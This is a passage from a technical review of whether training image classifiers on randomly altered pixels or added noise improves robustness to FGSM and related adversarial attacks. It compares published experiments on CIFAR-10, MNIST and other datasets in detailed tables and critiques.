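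Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the theory to other kinds of noise, including sparse noise, which is closer to changing a few pixels. They report that their bounds accurately predict how much random noise deep image classifiers can withstand.

All these theorems describe a classifier whose weights are already fixed. They explain why a network can be robust to noise and fragile under attack, but they don't predict what training on noise will do. They can be read as encouraging, because if the boundary stays nearly flat, the ratio between the two kinds of robustness is fixed, and a network that tolerates more noise must also have a larger L2 margin.

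### Errors in noise and the distance to the boundary

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, put that reading to the test. Around a given image, a linear classifier's errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes an error with probability μ, the L2 distance to the boundary is

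distance = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. In their example, σ is 0.1 and 1% of noisy images are misclassified, so the distance is about 0.23. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image at this σ lies 5.54 away from the original. Errors on one in a hundred noisy images thus imply an error more than twenty times closer than the noise itself.

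The formula also shows how slowly the margin grows as errors in noise become rarer:

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the boundary |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 |

Making errors ten thousand times rarer only doubles an image's margin, its distance from the decision boundary. With noise the same length as a four-pixel change (σ = 0.031), an image with a margin of 0.1 is misclassified in about 7 draws out of 10,000, and one with a margin of 0.15 in fewer than one in a million. Beyond that, the logarithmic loss still falls as confidence rises, but noise of this size causes almost no errors for training to correct.

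Ford and colleagues compared the formula with real networks by finding, for each test image, the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, and then using PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested ordinary networks and networks trained on Gaussian noise, using both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and also tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most points fell close to the line for a linear classifier, but individual images could be far from it. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one in the predicted class at 0.189. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024.

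Noise training and adversarial training both increased tolerance of noise and distance to the decision boundary. Noise training had the larger effect on tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance. The adversarially trained network also deviated most from the linear prediction, with a boundary further away than its errors in noise would suggest. Ford and colleagues conclude that training on Gaussian noise moderately improves adversarial robustness. This only partly supports the hope that training on a few randomly altered pixels will do the same, because their noise was dense and much heavier. They drew σ for each image between 0 and an upper limit. With a limit of 0.4, the average variance was about 55 times that of the four-pixel recipe.

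They also found that training on noise doesn't remove errors in noise. The CIFAR-10 networks in this table were tested with the same noise they were trained on:

| σ in training and testing (2019) | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

The noise in the first row is closest in length to a four-pixel change. The network trained on that noise already classified all its noisy training images correctly, so training it on more of the same noise would have corrected few errors.

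Resisting FGSM at the usual ε requires a much larger margin than these networks achieved. For a linear classifier with equal weights, FGSM moves the image straight towards the boundary by 1.74. A classifier with a margin that large would have an error rate below about seven in a million at σ = 0.4, but the network in the last row misclassified 38% of test images even at σ = 0.25. A smaller L2 margin would be enough if the weights were unequal, but the gap is so large that this may not help much.

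The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality proves part of the link between errors in noise and distance to the decision boundary. For any classifier, if Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ). Frequent errors in noise therefore rule out large margins around the noisy images. The inequality sets only an upper limit, so rare errors don't guarantee large margins. It also doesn't cover noise that changes only a few pixels, because such noise isn't Gaussian. For sparse noise, Ford and colleagues show pictures of the boundary near one CIFAR-10 image, drawn through errors they found with pepper noise, and describe them as showing the same phenomenon.

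Their measurements on sparse noise give mixed evidence. On CIFAR-10 images with impulse noise, a kind of sparse noise, an ordinary network scored 53.3%, an adversarially trained one 68.8%, and one trained on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.1 scored 81.5%. Here all the defences went together. On handwritten digits they did not:

| Network for handwritten digits (tested 2019) | Clean | Pepper noise, 20% | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 |
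| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 81.4% | 96.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 98.4% | 27.5% | 78.2% |

The adversarially trained network resists small changes to every pixel but performs much worse than the ordinary one under sparse noise. Ford and colleagues cite an earlier explanation that the network learned to threshold its input. If it treats every pixel below some level as black and every pixel above it as white, small changes disappear, but a speck that crosses the level still has its full effect. A median filter does the reverse, removing specks but letting small shifts through, so a network can have either kind of robustness without the other.

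Noise training also reduced accuracy on low-contrast images. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe loss of contrast, the ordinary network scored 85.7% and the one trained on noise with σ up to 0.1 scored 19.4%. A penalty on steep slopes may be part of the reason, since a network that responds weakly to small differences can't easily tell classes apart when all the differences are small.

### Flat minima

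*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) gives a newer explanation, based on the network's weights. A small change to an image can have the same effect on the output as a small change to the weights. So if the loss stays low throughout a small ball around each training image, it must also stay low when the weights change slightly, which makes the weights a flat minimum. Yoo and Yoon then derive a bound on the error under shifts in the data, and the bound gets tighter as the ball gets larger.

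The argument assumes that every point in the ball around the original image has some chance of appearing in training. Four-pixel changes don't meet this condition, because each altered CIFAR-10 image lies in one of about 45 billion slices, one for each choice of four pixels. Each slice has only 12 of the 3,072 dimensions, so together the slices have no volume. If the program instead gives each pixel its own 4-in-1,024 chance of a random colour, all the pixels can change at once and the assumption technically holds. But the probability that they all change is about 1 in 10²⁴⁶⁶, so the theorem gives no practical reassurance.

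The experiments raise a more serious problem. Yoo and Yoon trained networks with five established ways of altering images, such as mixing several transformed copies of a photograph or changing its style. None of the five is random pixel noise. On CIFAR-10, the three methods that produced some images close to the originals led to flatter minima on all three of the paper's measures. The error rates below show how these networks did under PGD attacks:

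| Training on CIFAR-10 (2025) | Error on corrupted images | Error under L2 attack | Error under L∞ attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 30.5% | 77.7% | 98.5% |
| AugMix | 15.2% | 70.7% | 99.6% |
| RandAugment | 19.7% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| PixMix | 10.6% | 65.2% | 99.5% |

Flatter minima came with much better accuracy on corrupted images and some improvement against L2 attacks. All three networks did slightly worse than the ordinary one against L∞ attacks, which include FGSM. The last column therefore doesn't support an effect on L∞ attacks, although Yoo and Yoon read their results as strong support for the theory across different kinds of robustness. The pattern resembles the made-up task above, where averaging increased the L2 margin 55-fold and left the L∞ margin unchanged. However, PGD is stronger than FGSM, so these figures don't rule out a small gain against a single-step attack.

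### What a more robust boundary looks like

Paiton and colleagues measured the decision boundary using pairs of CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. They trained one network in each pair normally and the other adversarially, with perturbations that had an L2 norm of up to 0.5. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label. They then searched for the shortest one at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 directions.

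The table shows the accuracy that remains when an attacker can move an image a given distance along the nearest direction or along the tenth:

| Distance (2026) | Ordinary, nearest direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, nearest direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
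| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |

In the ordinary network, the boundary lies within 0.5 of every test image in at least ten separate directions, so a defence that blocked only the nearest would leave at least nine others. Adversarial training moved the boundary outwards along all ten, increasing the typical margin from about 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1. By the half-space formula, a margin of 0.5 is sixteen standard deviations of four-pixel-sized noise. Random noise would almost never cause an error at that distance, so training on it could hardly move the boundary that far out.

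Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter. This flattening was clearest in the directions the attack had found and weaker in random ones. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or test accuracy did. They compared ordinary with adversarial training but did not include training on a few randomly altered pixels. Applying their measurements to a network trained this way would show whether its boundary had moved outwards in the directions that matter to an attacker.

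## Experiments that alter, drop or swap a subset of pixels

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have tested whether training on images with a few randomly altered pixels defends against FGSM. The closest evidence comes from related experiments, most of which alter far more of the image or use a different attack.

### Patches and masks

The most direct FGSM results come from methods that alter a connected patch of each training image instead of scattered pixels. *Patch augmentation* tested one of them on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with a small residual network:

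| Attack | Ordinary training | Training with patches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, ε = 0.001 | 64.3% | 72.5% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 13.8% | 20.1% |

These figures are from *Patch augmentation* (2019). Both gains are too large to result from the choice of 1,000 images, though two training runs of the same network can also differ under attack. At ε = 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, the better network still misclassified four out of five images. Results for patches are also a poor guide to the effect of altering a few pixels, because a patch can hide a whole part of an object and force the network to use the rest, while four altered pixels hide almost nothing.

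*An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) collects FGSM error rates for more methods of this kind, including Cutout, which blanks out a random square. The method that clearly performed best in its comparison also used adversarial training.

Random pixel changes can also support adversarial training. The overfitting seen in FGSM training can set in suddenly, which is known as catastrophic overfitting. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) tried setting random pixels to zero before computing each FGSM perturbation. Masking 10% or 20% of the pixels delayed catastrophic overfitting until almost the end of training. But these networks also trained on FGSM images, so we can't tell from this result whether masking would have any effect by itself.

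### Dropping most of the image

Hosseini and colleagues ran the most detailed attack tests on networks trained with missing pixels. They used a 110-layer residual network (ResNet-110) for CIFAR-10 and a 20-layer one (ResNet-20) for the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a set of traffic-sign photographs. During training, they used a new drop rate for each image. At test time, the networks again received only a random sample of each image's values.

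They attacked with PGD under three kinds of limit. Their pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the L2 and L∞ limits below are half the paper's figures, to match the 0-to-1 scale:

| Limit on the perturbation | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | 3% of pixels | 3% of pixels |
| L2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| L∞ | 16/255 | 8/255 |

For each limit, they tried two loss functions and ran both attacks that aimed for any wrong label and attacks that aimed for a particular one. They kept whichever result was worst for the defence.

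The paper reports gains in robust accuracy under all three limits on both datasets, but plots them as curves without giving exact values. The gains grow with the drop rate at test time. The best results were against the L0 attack, where the defence classified ten random samples of each image, averaged the probabilities, and gave no label if the average was spread too evenly across the labels. With this method, accuracy under attack was about the same as accuracy on clean images at high drop rates. This makes sense because, at a drop rate of 90%, any particular value an attacker depends on is missing from nine out of ten samples.

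The paper describes the loss of clean accuracy as small. At a drop rate of 90%, clean accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on traffic signs but by about 11 on CIFAR-10, where the error rate nearly tripled.

Random dropping can make an attack look weaker than it is, because the gradient for one random sample is a poor guide to the next. Hosseini and colleagues did account for this. Their attack drew ten masks, computed the gradient at the values each mask kept, and averaged the results:

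Δ = average over M of ∇L(x∘M)∘M

Here M is a mask of ones and zeros, and ∘ multiplies two images value by value.

Ten masks are few for a drop rate of 90%, though. The chance that all ten drop a given value is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so each averaged gradient is zero for about a third of the image. Most of the other entries come from only one or two masks. Averaging over several hundred masks would probably have made the attack stronger, so the curves may overstate the networks' robustness.

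The bigger problem with random few-pixel training is that the network still receives the whole image at test time, including every value the attacker altered. Robustness rose with the drop rate at test time, so at least part of it came from hiding those values. Certified defences based on random ablation use the same idea.

### Do missing pixels teach robust features?

Hosseini and colleagues explain their result with an earlier argument by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues about adversarial training. In a simple two-label problem, adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the few features that predict the label strongly and ignore the many that predict it weakly. The weak features can improve accuracy on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can easily manipulate them to cause errors.

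The position of an object varies between photographs, so no fixed set of pixels can serve as the strong features. Hosseini and colleagues therefore look for a set of pixels that together predict the label well. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so once a network receives one of them, the others add little information, while more distant pixels add more. Keeping a small random sample of pixels removes most of the redundant neighbours, and Hosseini and colleagues regard the remaining pixels as robust features.

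Their evidence for this comes from the network's first layer, where small filters combine each pixel with its neighbours. After training with 90% of values missing, the filters put nearly all their weight on the central pixel. Mądry and colleagues had seen similarly concentrated filters in an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits. The resemblance is suggestive, but the missing values offer a simpler explanation. Any given neighbour is usually missing during training, so the network could learn to stop using filters that depend on neighbours without becoming any harder to attack.

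Two further experiments in the same paper make the explanation look weaker. In one, Hosseini and colleagues trained a network to label images with 90% of their values missing, but to give every label the same probability when given a whole image. It classified 78.9% of the damaged images correctly, about two percentage points fewer than a network trained on damaged images alone. So a network can learn to recognise damaged images without learning to classify whole ones. Separating the two tasks completely would be harder with four altered pixels, because those images are so close to the originals, but good accuracy on altered images still doesn't guarantee a better response to intact ones.

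In the other experiment, the network had to give equal probabilities whenever random noise had moved the remaining values up or down by 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. It correctly classified 80.9% of the damaged images without noise, almost the same as before. The paper gives no figure for how well it recognised the noisy ones. If it did learn both tasks, a network given a tenth of an image can still respond strongly to changes as small as those FGSM makes, so dropping pixels wouldn't by itself remove that sensitivity.

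The explanation also depends on removing most of each pixel's neighbours. When only four of 1,024 pixels are altered, nearly all the neighbours remain, so the alteration should do little to reduce the network's reliance on weak features. Even if the explanation is right for a drop rate of 90%, it gives almost no support to the few-pixel recipe.

### Salt and pepper in a robustness competition

Liu and colleagues came closer to the recipe in one respect, because they altered pixels only during training. Their entry in a 2022 data-centric robustness challenge placed eighth among 3,691 teams, with a final score 20.03% above the baseline. The organisers tested each entry on clean, corrupted and adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 test images.

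The final entry mixed several kinds of altered image, but the team first tested each kind alone. The table shows the results for one of their two networks, PreActResNet-18:

| Training images (2022) | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 99.2% | 63.5% | 37.2% |
| Salt and pepper, 40% of pixels | 96.4% | 71.6% | 54.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.9% | 69.7% | 64.3% |
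| FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 38.9% | 23.5% | 27.6% |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 73.0% | 44.1% | 78.6% |

Training with salt-and-pepper noise alone raised accuracy on adversarial images by 17 points on one network and by 15 points, from 38.0% to 53.3%, on the other, a wide residual network. This is the largest measured gain against adversarial images from sparse noise used only in training, and it is unlikely to be due to chance, since it appeared on both networks.

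However, the organisers made the adversarial images in advance by attacking a group of other networks, so this doesn't test FGSM on the trained network itself. Such images often fool a new network too, but they aren't computed from its gradient. Training on heavy noise may make a network different enough from the attacked ones that these images no longer fool it, even if an attack using its own gradient would work just as well. Attacking the trained networks with their own gradients would have shown whether they resisted FGSM or only images made for other networks.

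The sparse noise also altered the images far more than changing four pixels would. Gaussian noise with only about a fifth of its L2 length gave a larger gain on adversarial images. The poor result from training on FGSM images isn't evidence against ordinary adversarial training, because Liu and colleagues computed those images only once, using a network already trained on clean images.

It is impossible to tell how much salt and pepper contributed to the competition entry, because all ten mixtures the team compared contained 10,000 salt-and-pepper images and 10,000 Gaussian ones. The best mixture also included PGD images at ε = 8/255. Training on that mixture with the salt-and-pepper images replaced by clean ones would have answered the question. The separate results show that salt and pepper can help on these test images, but it may have added little once the Gaussian and PGD images were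 present.

### Defences against the one-pixel attack

Studies of the one-pixel attack seem a natural place to look for this kind of training. In 2023, Arvidsson, Al-Mashahedi and Boldt, in *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, compared defences on the same three types of network that Su and colleagues had attacked. They trained each type on ordinary images, on images that they had rotated, shifted, zoomed or mirrored, and on a set that included images with Gaussian noise. They then attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The table counts how many correctly classified images the attack changed to a wrong label:

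| Network | Ordinary training | Rotated, shifted and so on | Gaussian noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-convolutional | 358 of 801 (45%) | 304 of 841 (36%) | 219 of 498 (44%) |
| Network in Network | 382 of 854 (45%) | 346 of 830 (42%) | 270 of 850 (32%) |
| VGG16 | 527 of 815 (65%) | 484 of 825 (59%) | 446 of 841 (53%) |

Both kinds of training usually helped a little. The exception was the all-convolutional network trained with Gaussian noise, which correctly classified only half of the clean images. The comparison didn't include training on sparse noise, although that is the kind most similar to the attack, or any tests of FGSM.

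A 3 × 3 median filter applied at test time corrected more than half of the successful attacks on each ordinary network. Such a filter offers little protection against an evenly spread FGSM perturbation, so a defence could do well throughout this comparison and still be useless against FGSM.

The review by Morshed and colleagues, which covers studies up to February 2026, lists defences including denoising, JPEG compression, autoencoders and data augmentation, but has no separate entry for training on randomly altered pixels. Morshed and colleagues also found that nearly all the evidence comes from older convolutional networks, with virtually no standardised tests on vision transformers, the newer design behind many current image models. Even the one-pixel results may therefore not carry over to vision transformers.

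### Testing robust networks with random pixel swaps

The reverse experiment starts with a network that already resists gradient attacks and asks whether it also tolerates random sparse changes. If the two kinds of robustness had a common cause, it should. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, tried this by swapping randomly chosen values within CIFAR-10 test images, treating each colour channel separately. With 26% of the values swapped, the networks scored:

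| Network (2018) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary wide residual network | 15.4% |
| The same type, adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues | 31.7% |
| Four-layer network with adversarial training and weight decay | 63.1% |

Weight decay penalises large weights during training. The four-layer network was the most robust, although it had only 0.4% as many parameters as the large networks.

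Adversarial training roughly doubled accuracy here, which fits a common cause. But Ford and colleagues found that their adversarially trained network for handwritten digits did much worse than an ordinary one under pepper noise. Galloway and colleagues also list "randomly flipping just five pixels" among the known weaknesses of PGD-trained digit classifiers. The connection between the two kinds of robustness therefore seems to depend on the images and the network.

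Which network does better also depends on how many values change. The small network overtook the ordinary one only when more than about 5% of values were swapped, and it overtook the adversarially trained one at about 11%. The large networks were still ahead at 0.4%, the share of pixels that a four-pixel method alters.

The ranking of the networks changed again when an attacker chose which values to alter. Galloway and colleagues used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which uses the gradient to pick pairs of influential values and sets them to their maximum. The attack could change up to 1% of the values and had to produce a particular wrong label. It succeeded in 28.4% of attempts on the large adversarially trained network and 26.9% on the small one. The large network had handled random swaps of up to 1% of the values better, so tolerance of random changes was a poor guide to resistance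 to chosen ones, even when both altered few values.

*Noisy Feature Mixup* (2021) found a similar split with a method that combines noise with blended training examples. Networks trained with a lot of noise did better than PGD-trained ones on salt-and-pepper images, which neither group had seen in training, but they were less robust to PGD.

The clearest example comes from a linear classifier that Galloway and colleagues trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, a task taken from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 work. Training on FGSM images raised accuracy under the attack from 1% to about 71% at ε = 0.25. But turning about 20 carefully chosen pixels white reduced that classifier's accuracy to chance, while an ordinary classifier remained accurate. The comparison somewhat favoured the ordinary classifier, because the pixels were chosen using the weights of other classifiers, including the FGSM-trained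 one. Even so, training on FGSM images had made the classifier more vulnerable to changes in a few pixels.

The same task also provides some indirect encouragement for noise training. Galloway and colleagues trained linear classifiers from scratch with strong weight decay:

| Training | Error on clean digits | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline (2014) | 1.6% | 99% |
| Penalty on squared weights | about 4% | 64% |
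| Penalty on absolute weights | about 4% | 43% |

Training a linear classifier on small random changes also penalises squared weights, so strong enough noise might give a gain like the one in the second row. Handwritten digits suit this mechanism well because the classifier gives small non-zero weights to each image's black border, which carries no information about the digit.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights throughout training, while the penalty from random changes fades as the classifier becomes confident. Penalising absolute weights also worked better, as the mathematics predicts. No one has reported repeating this experiment with random pixel changes in place of weight decay, though it would take only minutes to run.

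### A weak negative result on handwritten digits

In *Analysing adversarial inputs to Deep Neural Networks*, an unpublished project report, Patil and Gupta shuffled 50 or 100 randomly chosen pixels in MNIST images. They used the same secret shuffle for every image in training and testing. Adversarial images made with PGD on another network fooled an undefended network 97.8% of the time. The rate was 97.6% with 50 pixels shuffled, 97.5% with 100, and 82% with all 784.

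This is weak evidence at best. Because the shuffle was fixed, the network could learn the new layout instead of having to cope with unpredictable damage, and many of the shuffled pixels would have been black background. The report's attack could also change each pixel by up to 1.0, enough to turn any black pixel white. A defence could give useful protection at ε = 0.1 or 0.25 and still fail this test.

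### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | Dataset | Share of pixels or values changed | Training or test time | Attack | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Patch augmentation* | CIFAR-10 | A connected patch | Training | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | Accuracy rose from 13.8% to 20.1% |
| Hosseini and colleagues | GTSRB and CIFAR-10 | 0–100% in training, high rates in testing | Both | PGD with L0, L2 and L∞ limits | Robustness rose with the drop rate; at 90%, clean accuracy fell by about 4 and 11 points |
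| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 40% | Training | Images made on other networks | Accuracy rose from 37.2% to 54.1% and from 38.0% to 53.3% |
| Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5–20% | Training | None | Accuracy improved on noisy images |
| Arvidsson and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | One pixel, found by search | Test | One-pixel attack | 45–65% of correct labels changed after ordinary training, 32–59% after the other two kinds |
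| Galloway and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 26% | Test | Random swaps | Accuracy was 15.4%, 31.7% and 63.1% on three networks |
| Galloway and colleagues | MNIST, 3s and 7s | About 20 chosen pixels (2.6%) | Test | Chosen pixels turned white | The FGSM-trained classifier did no better than chance |
| Patil and Gupta (unpublished) | MNIST | 6% or 13%, in a fixed shuffle | Both | PGD images made on another network | Attack success was 97.6% and 97.5%, against 97.8% undefended |

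## Experiments that add random noise to every pixel

The paper that introduced FGSM also tested random noise as a defence. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training on FGSM images made a network much harder to fool, and they ran control experiments to see whether random noise of the same size would work as well. Their noise was dense (it changed every pixel), but the experiments are otherwise closer to random few-pixel training than most of the work on missing or swapped pixels, because they added noise only during training and tested the network against FGSM itself.

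### The control experiments of 2014

They used MNIST and a maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. For one network, they moved every pixel of each training image up or down by exactly 0.25, choosing the direction at random. For another, they moved each pixel by a random amount between −0.25 and 0.25. The FGSM attack also used ε = 0.25:

| Training (2014) | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
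| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Every pixel moved by ±0.25 | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Every pixel moved by up to 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM images | 17.9% | 81.4% |

One kind of noise lowered the error rate by three points and the other raised it by one. The paper gives a single figure for each, so variation between training runs could easily account for both differences.

The ±0.25 noise allows a fair comparison with the FGSM perturbation because it has the same L∞ size and the same L2 size, 7.0. The two differ only in which pixels go up and which go down. Because of that difference, a classifier trained with the noise misclassifies 86% of FGSM examples, while one trained with FGSM perturbations misclassifies 18%.

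Goodfellow and colleagues explain the failure by noting that noise with zero mean and independent values has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, including the input gradient. Suppose all 784 entries of the gradient have the same size g. FGSM, changing each pixel by 0.25, then raises the loss by about 784 × 0.25 × g, or 196g. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by the same amount typically changes the loss by 7g, and half of all such patterns lower it. Fewer than one in 10⁴² random patterns would raise the loss even half as much as FGSM does.

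Random noise can affect training even when the changes it causes average to zero, because the squares of those changes don't cancel, and they penalize steep slopes. But the experiments suggest that this penalty was too weak to matter here, even when the noise vector was as long as the attack's.

### Gaussian noise as a defence in its own right

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) argued the opposite in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*. They proposed adding Gaussian noise to the training images, so that the network minimises its average loss over both the noise and the images.

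They argued first that adversarial training usually strengthens a network in one direction per image, which leaves it open to attack from all the others, while random noise covers many directions. This is true, but the noise moves the image only slightly in each, since on a CIFAR-10 image only about 1/55 of the noise's length lies along any particular direction. Their criticism of adversarial training also fits training on single-step attacks better than it fits the PGD training that Mądry and colleagues published the same year.

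Their second reason was that Gaussian noise, unlike uniform noise, encourages the network to become gradually less confident as an image moves away from a training example. This reasoning holds for a single pixel, where small changes are common and large ones rare, but not for a whole image. The lengths of Gaussian perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image nearly all fall between 54σ and 57σ, so the network almost never receives a slightly noisy image unless σ varies. Uniform noise with the same variance produces perturbations in a similarly narrow range of lengths, so there is little reason to expect different results from it.

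Zantedeschi and colleagues report that their defence outperformed earlier ones against several attacks, with almost no extra training cost and no loss of clean accuracy. However, the defence has a second part, a ceiling t on the output of each hidden unit:

f(x) = 0 if x < 0, x if 0 ≤ x < t, and t if x ≥ t

The ceiling limits how far a small change can grow as it passes through the layers. It also makes the derivative zero for every unit that has reached it, which can leave a gradient attack with less information to use. The main result therefore comes from combining noise with the ceiling, and noise alone may account for only part of it.

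Gaussian augmentation has since become a standard option in software. Nicolae and colleagues list as an important advantage that the noise does not depend on the attack, but for the same reason it mostly misses the directions an attacker uses.

### Ten fixed noisy copies of each image

The largest reported gains come from *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy* (Chernyak, Raj and colleagues, 2021). The researchers created as many as ten noisy copies of each training image before training and reused them in every epoch. The noise was uniform, between −0.3 and 0.3 on MNIST and between −16/255 and 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The attacks used ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two. For each setting, the researchers drew five sets of noise and trained a network on each.

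The table gives average accuracy under FGSM and under 100 steps of PGD:

| Fixed copies per image (2021) | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | SVHN, FGSM | SVHN, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 69.8% | 50.6% | 32.5% | 20.9% | 50.7% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 97.6% | 96.2% | 62.2% | 57.1% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 99.5% | 70.5% | 67.8% | 64.1% | 40.8% |

With ten copies, clean accuracy was 99.5% on MNIST, 93.6% on SVHN and 91.6% on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a network with twenty copies reached 80.2% accuracy under PGD. Among SVHN networks with ten copies, noise of up to 8/255 worked best, and noise of up to 32/255 reduced both clean and robust accuracy.

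The CIFAR-10 networks averaged 46.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, slightly above the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. They were also about four points more accurate on clean images. If these figures hold up, random noise can match an early form of adversarial training without computing any attacks, but there are several reasons to doubt this.

On MNIST, accuracy under PGD was the same as clean accuracy, so 100 steps of PGD apparently did not fool the networks on any images. FGSM, with one step and the same ε, fooled them on some. Images made on the other networks in the group also fooled them, lowering accuracy to 98.4%. When Chernyak and colleagues instead used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, accuracy was 90.0% under FGSM and 95.9% under PGD. On about 6% of the images, PGD must have missed errors that a single step found. Gradient masking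 typically produces this pattern, so the MNIST accuracy figures for PGD are too high by an unknown amount.

The CIFAR-10 results don't have this problem, since PGD was stronger there than FGSM or images from other networks. But accuracy kept falling as the attack took more steps, from 52.2% with 7 steps to 40.8% with 100, so a longer attack might have lowered it further. The five networks differed only in their random draws, yet their accuracy varied widely under 100 steps of PGD. The standard deviation was 11.2 points, compared with 2.7 under FGSM, and the best network scored 51.9%.

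The most revealing comparison is with noise drawn afresh in each epoch, which Chernyak and colleagues also tried on CIFAR-10. The uniform noise again went up to 16/255, and the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 16/255:

| Training on CIFAR-10 (2021) | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 46.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Fresh uniform noise | 95.2% | 51.6% | 8.2% | 4.2% |
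| Clean images and fresh uniform noise | 95.7% | 62.5% | 19.7% | 4.2% |
| Fresh Gaussian noise | 96.1% | 58.4% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Clean images and fresh Gaussian noise | 95.0% | 62.0% | 25.5% | 20.3% |
| Ten fixed copies, uniform noise | 91.6% | 64.1% | 46.4% | 40.8% |

(The paper prints the same 40-step and 100-step results for both rows with fresh uniform noise, so one pair may be a copying error.)

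Fresh noise helped against FGSM in every row, by 5 to 16 points. But under 100 steps of PGD, three of the four networks trained on it scored below 5%, and the fourth scored about half as much as the average network with fixed copies. The PGD results do not fit well with the theory behind the method. Chernyak and colleagues want the network to have a low average loss over all the points in a small box around each image, and they treat the noisy copies as a sample of those points. More copies should therefore be better, as they found when going from one to ten. Fresh noise gives the network a new sample in every epoch, or hundreds of points per image over their 700 epochs, so it should have done best.

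They suggest that the loss varies more during training when the noise keeps changing. Training time is another possible explanation. Ten copies make each epoch about ten times longer, so if all the networks trained for 700 epochs, those with fixed copies had roughly ten times as many updates. A network can also memorise fixed copies and become extremely confident on them, which could flatten the loss around them and weaken the gradient. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

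Each row for fresh noise also seems to come from a single network. Adding clean images to the fresh uniform noise raised accuracy under FGSM by 11 points, although clean images contain no noise, so some of that gain is probably chance. The ordinary network's 46.4% is surprisingly high, given that the undefended network in *Patch augmentation* scored 13.8% at nearly the same ε. Because undefended networks can differ this much, a five-point gain in a single run is hard to interpret.

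All the attacks in the paper used the gradient of a network, either the one under attack or another. Someone should repeat the experiment with equal numbers of updates and with attacks that don't use gradients before anyone treats fixed noise as a substitute for adversarial training.

### Heavy noise on two-class problems

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried much heavier noise. They split CIFAR-10 into pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and automobiles, and trained a small convolutional network to tell each pair apart. During training only, the network's first layer added new uniform noise to each image every time it passed through.

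Their attack was close to FGSM but moved the image along the gradient itself instead of its sign. It tried 256 lengths between 0 and 5 and recorded the shortest one that changed the answer. They reported the noise results for nine pairs of classes, and averaging the test figures over those pairs gives:

| Noise in training (2023) | Clean accuracy | Correct images that the attack could flip | Average L2 size of the shortest successful attack |
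| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| Up to 0.1 | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
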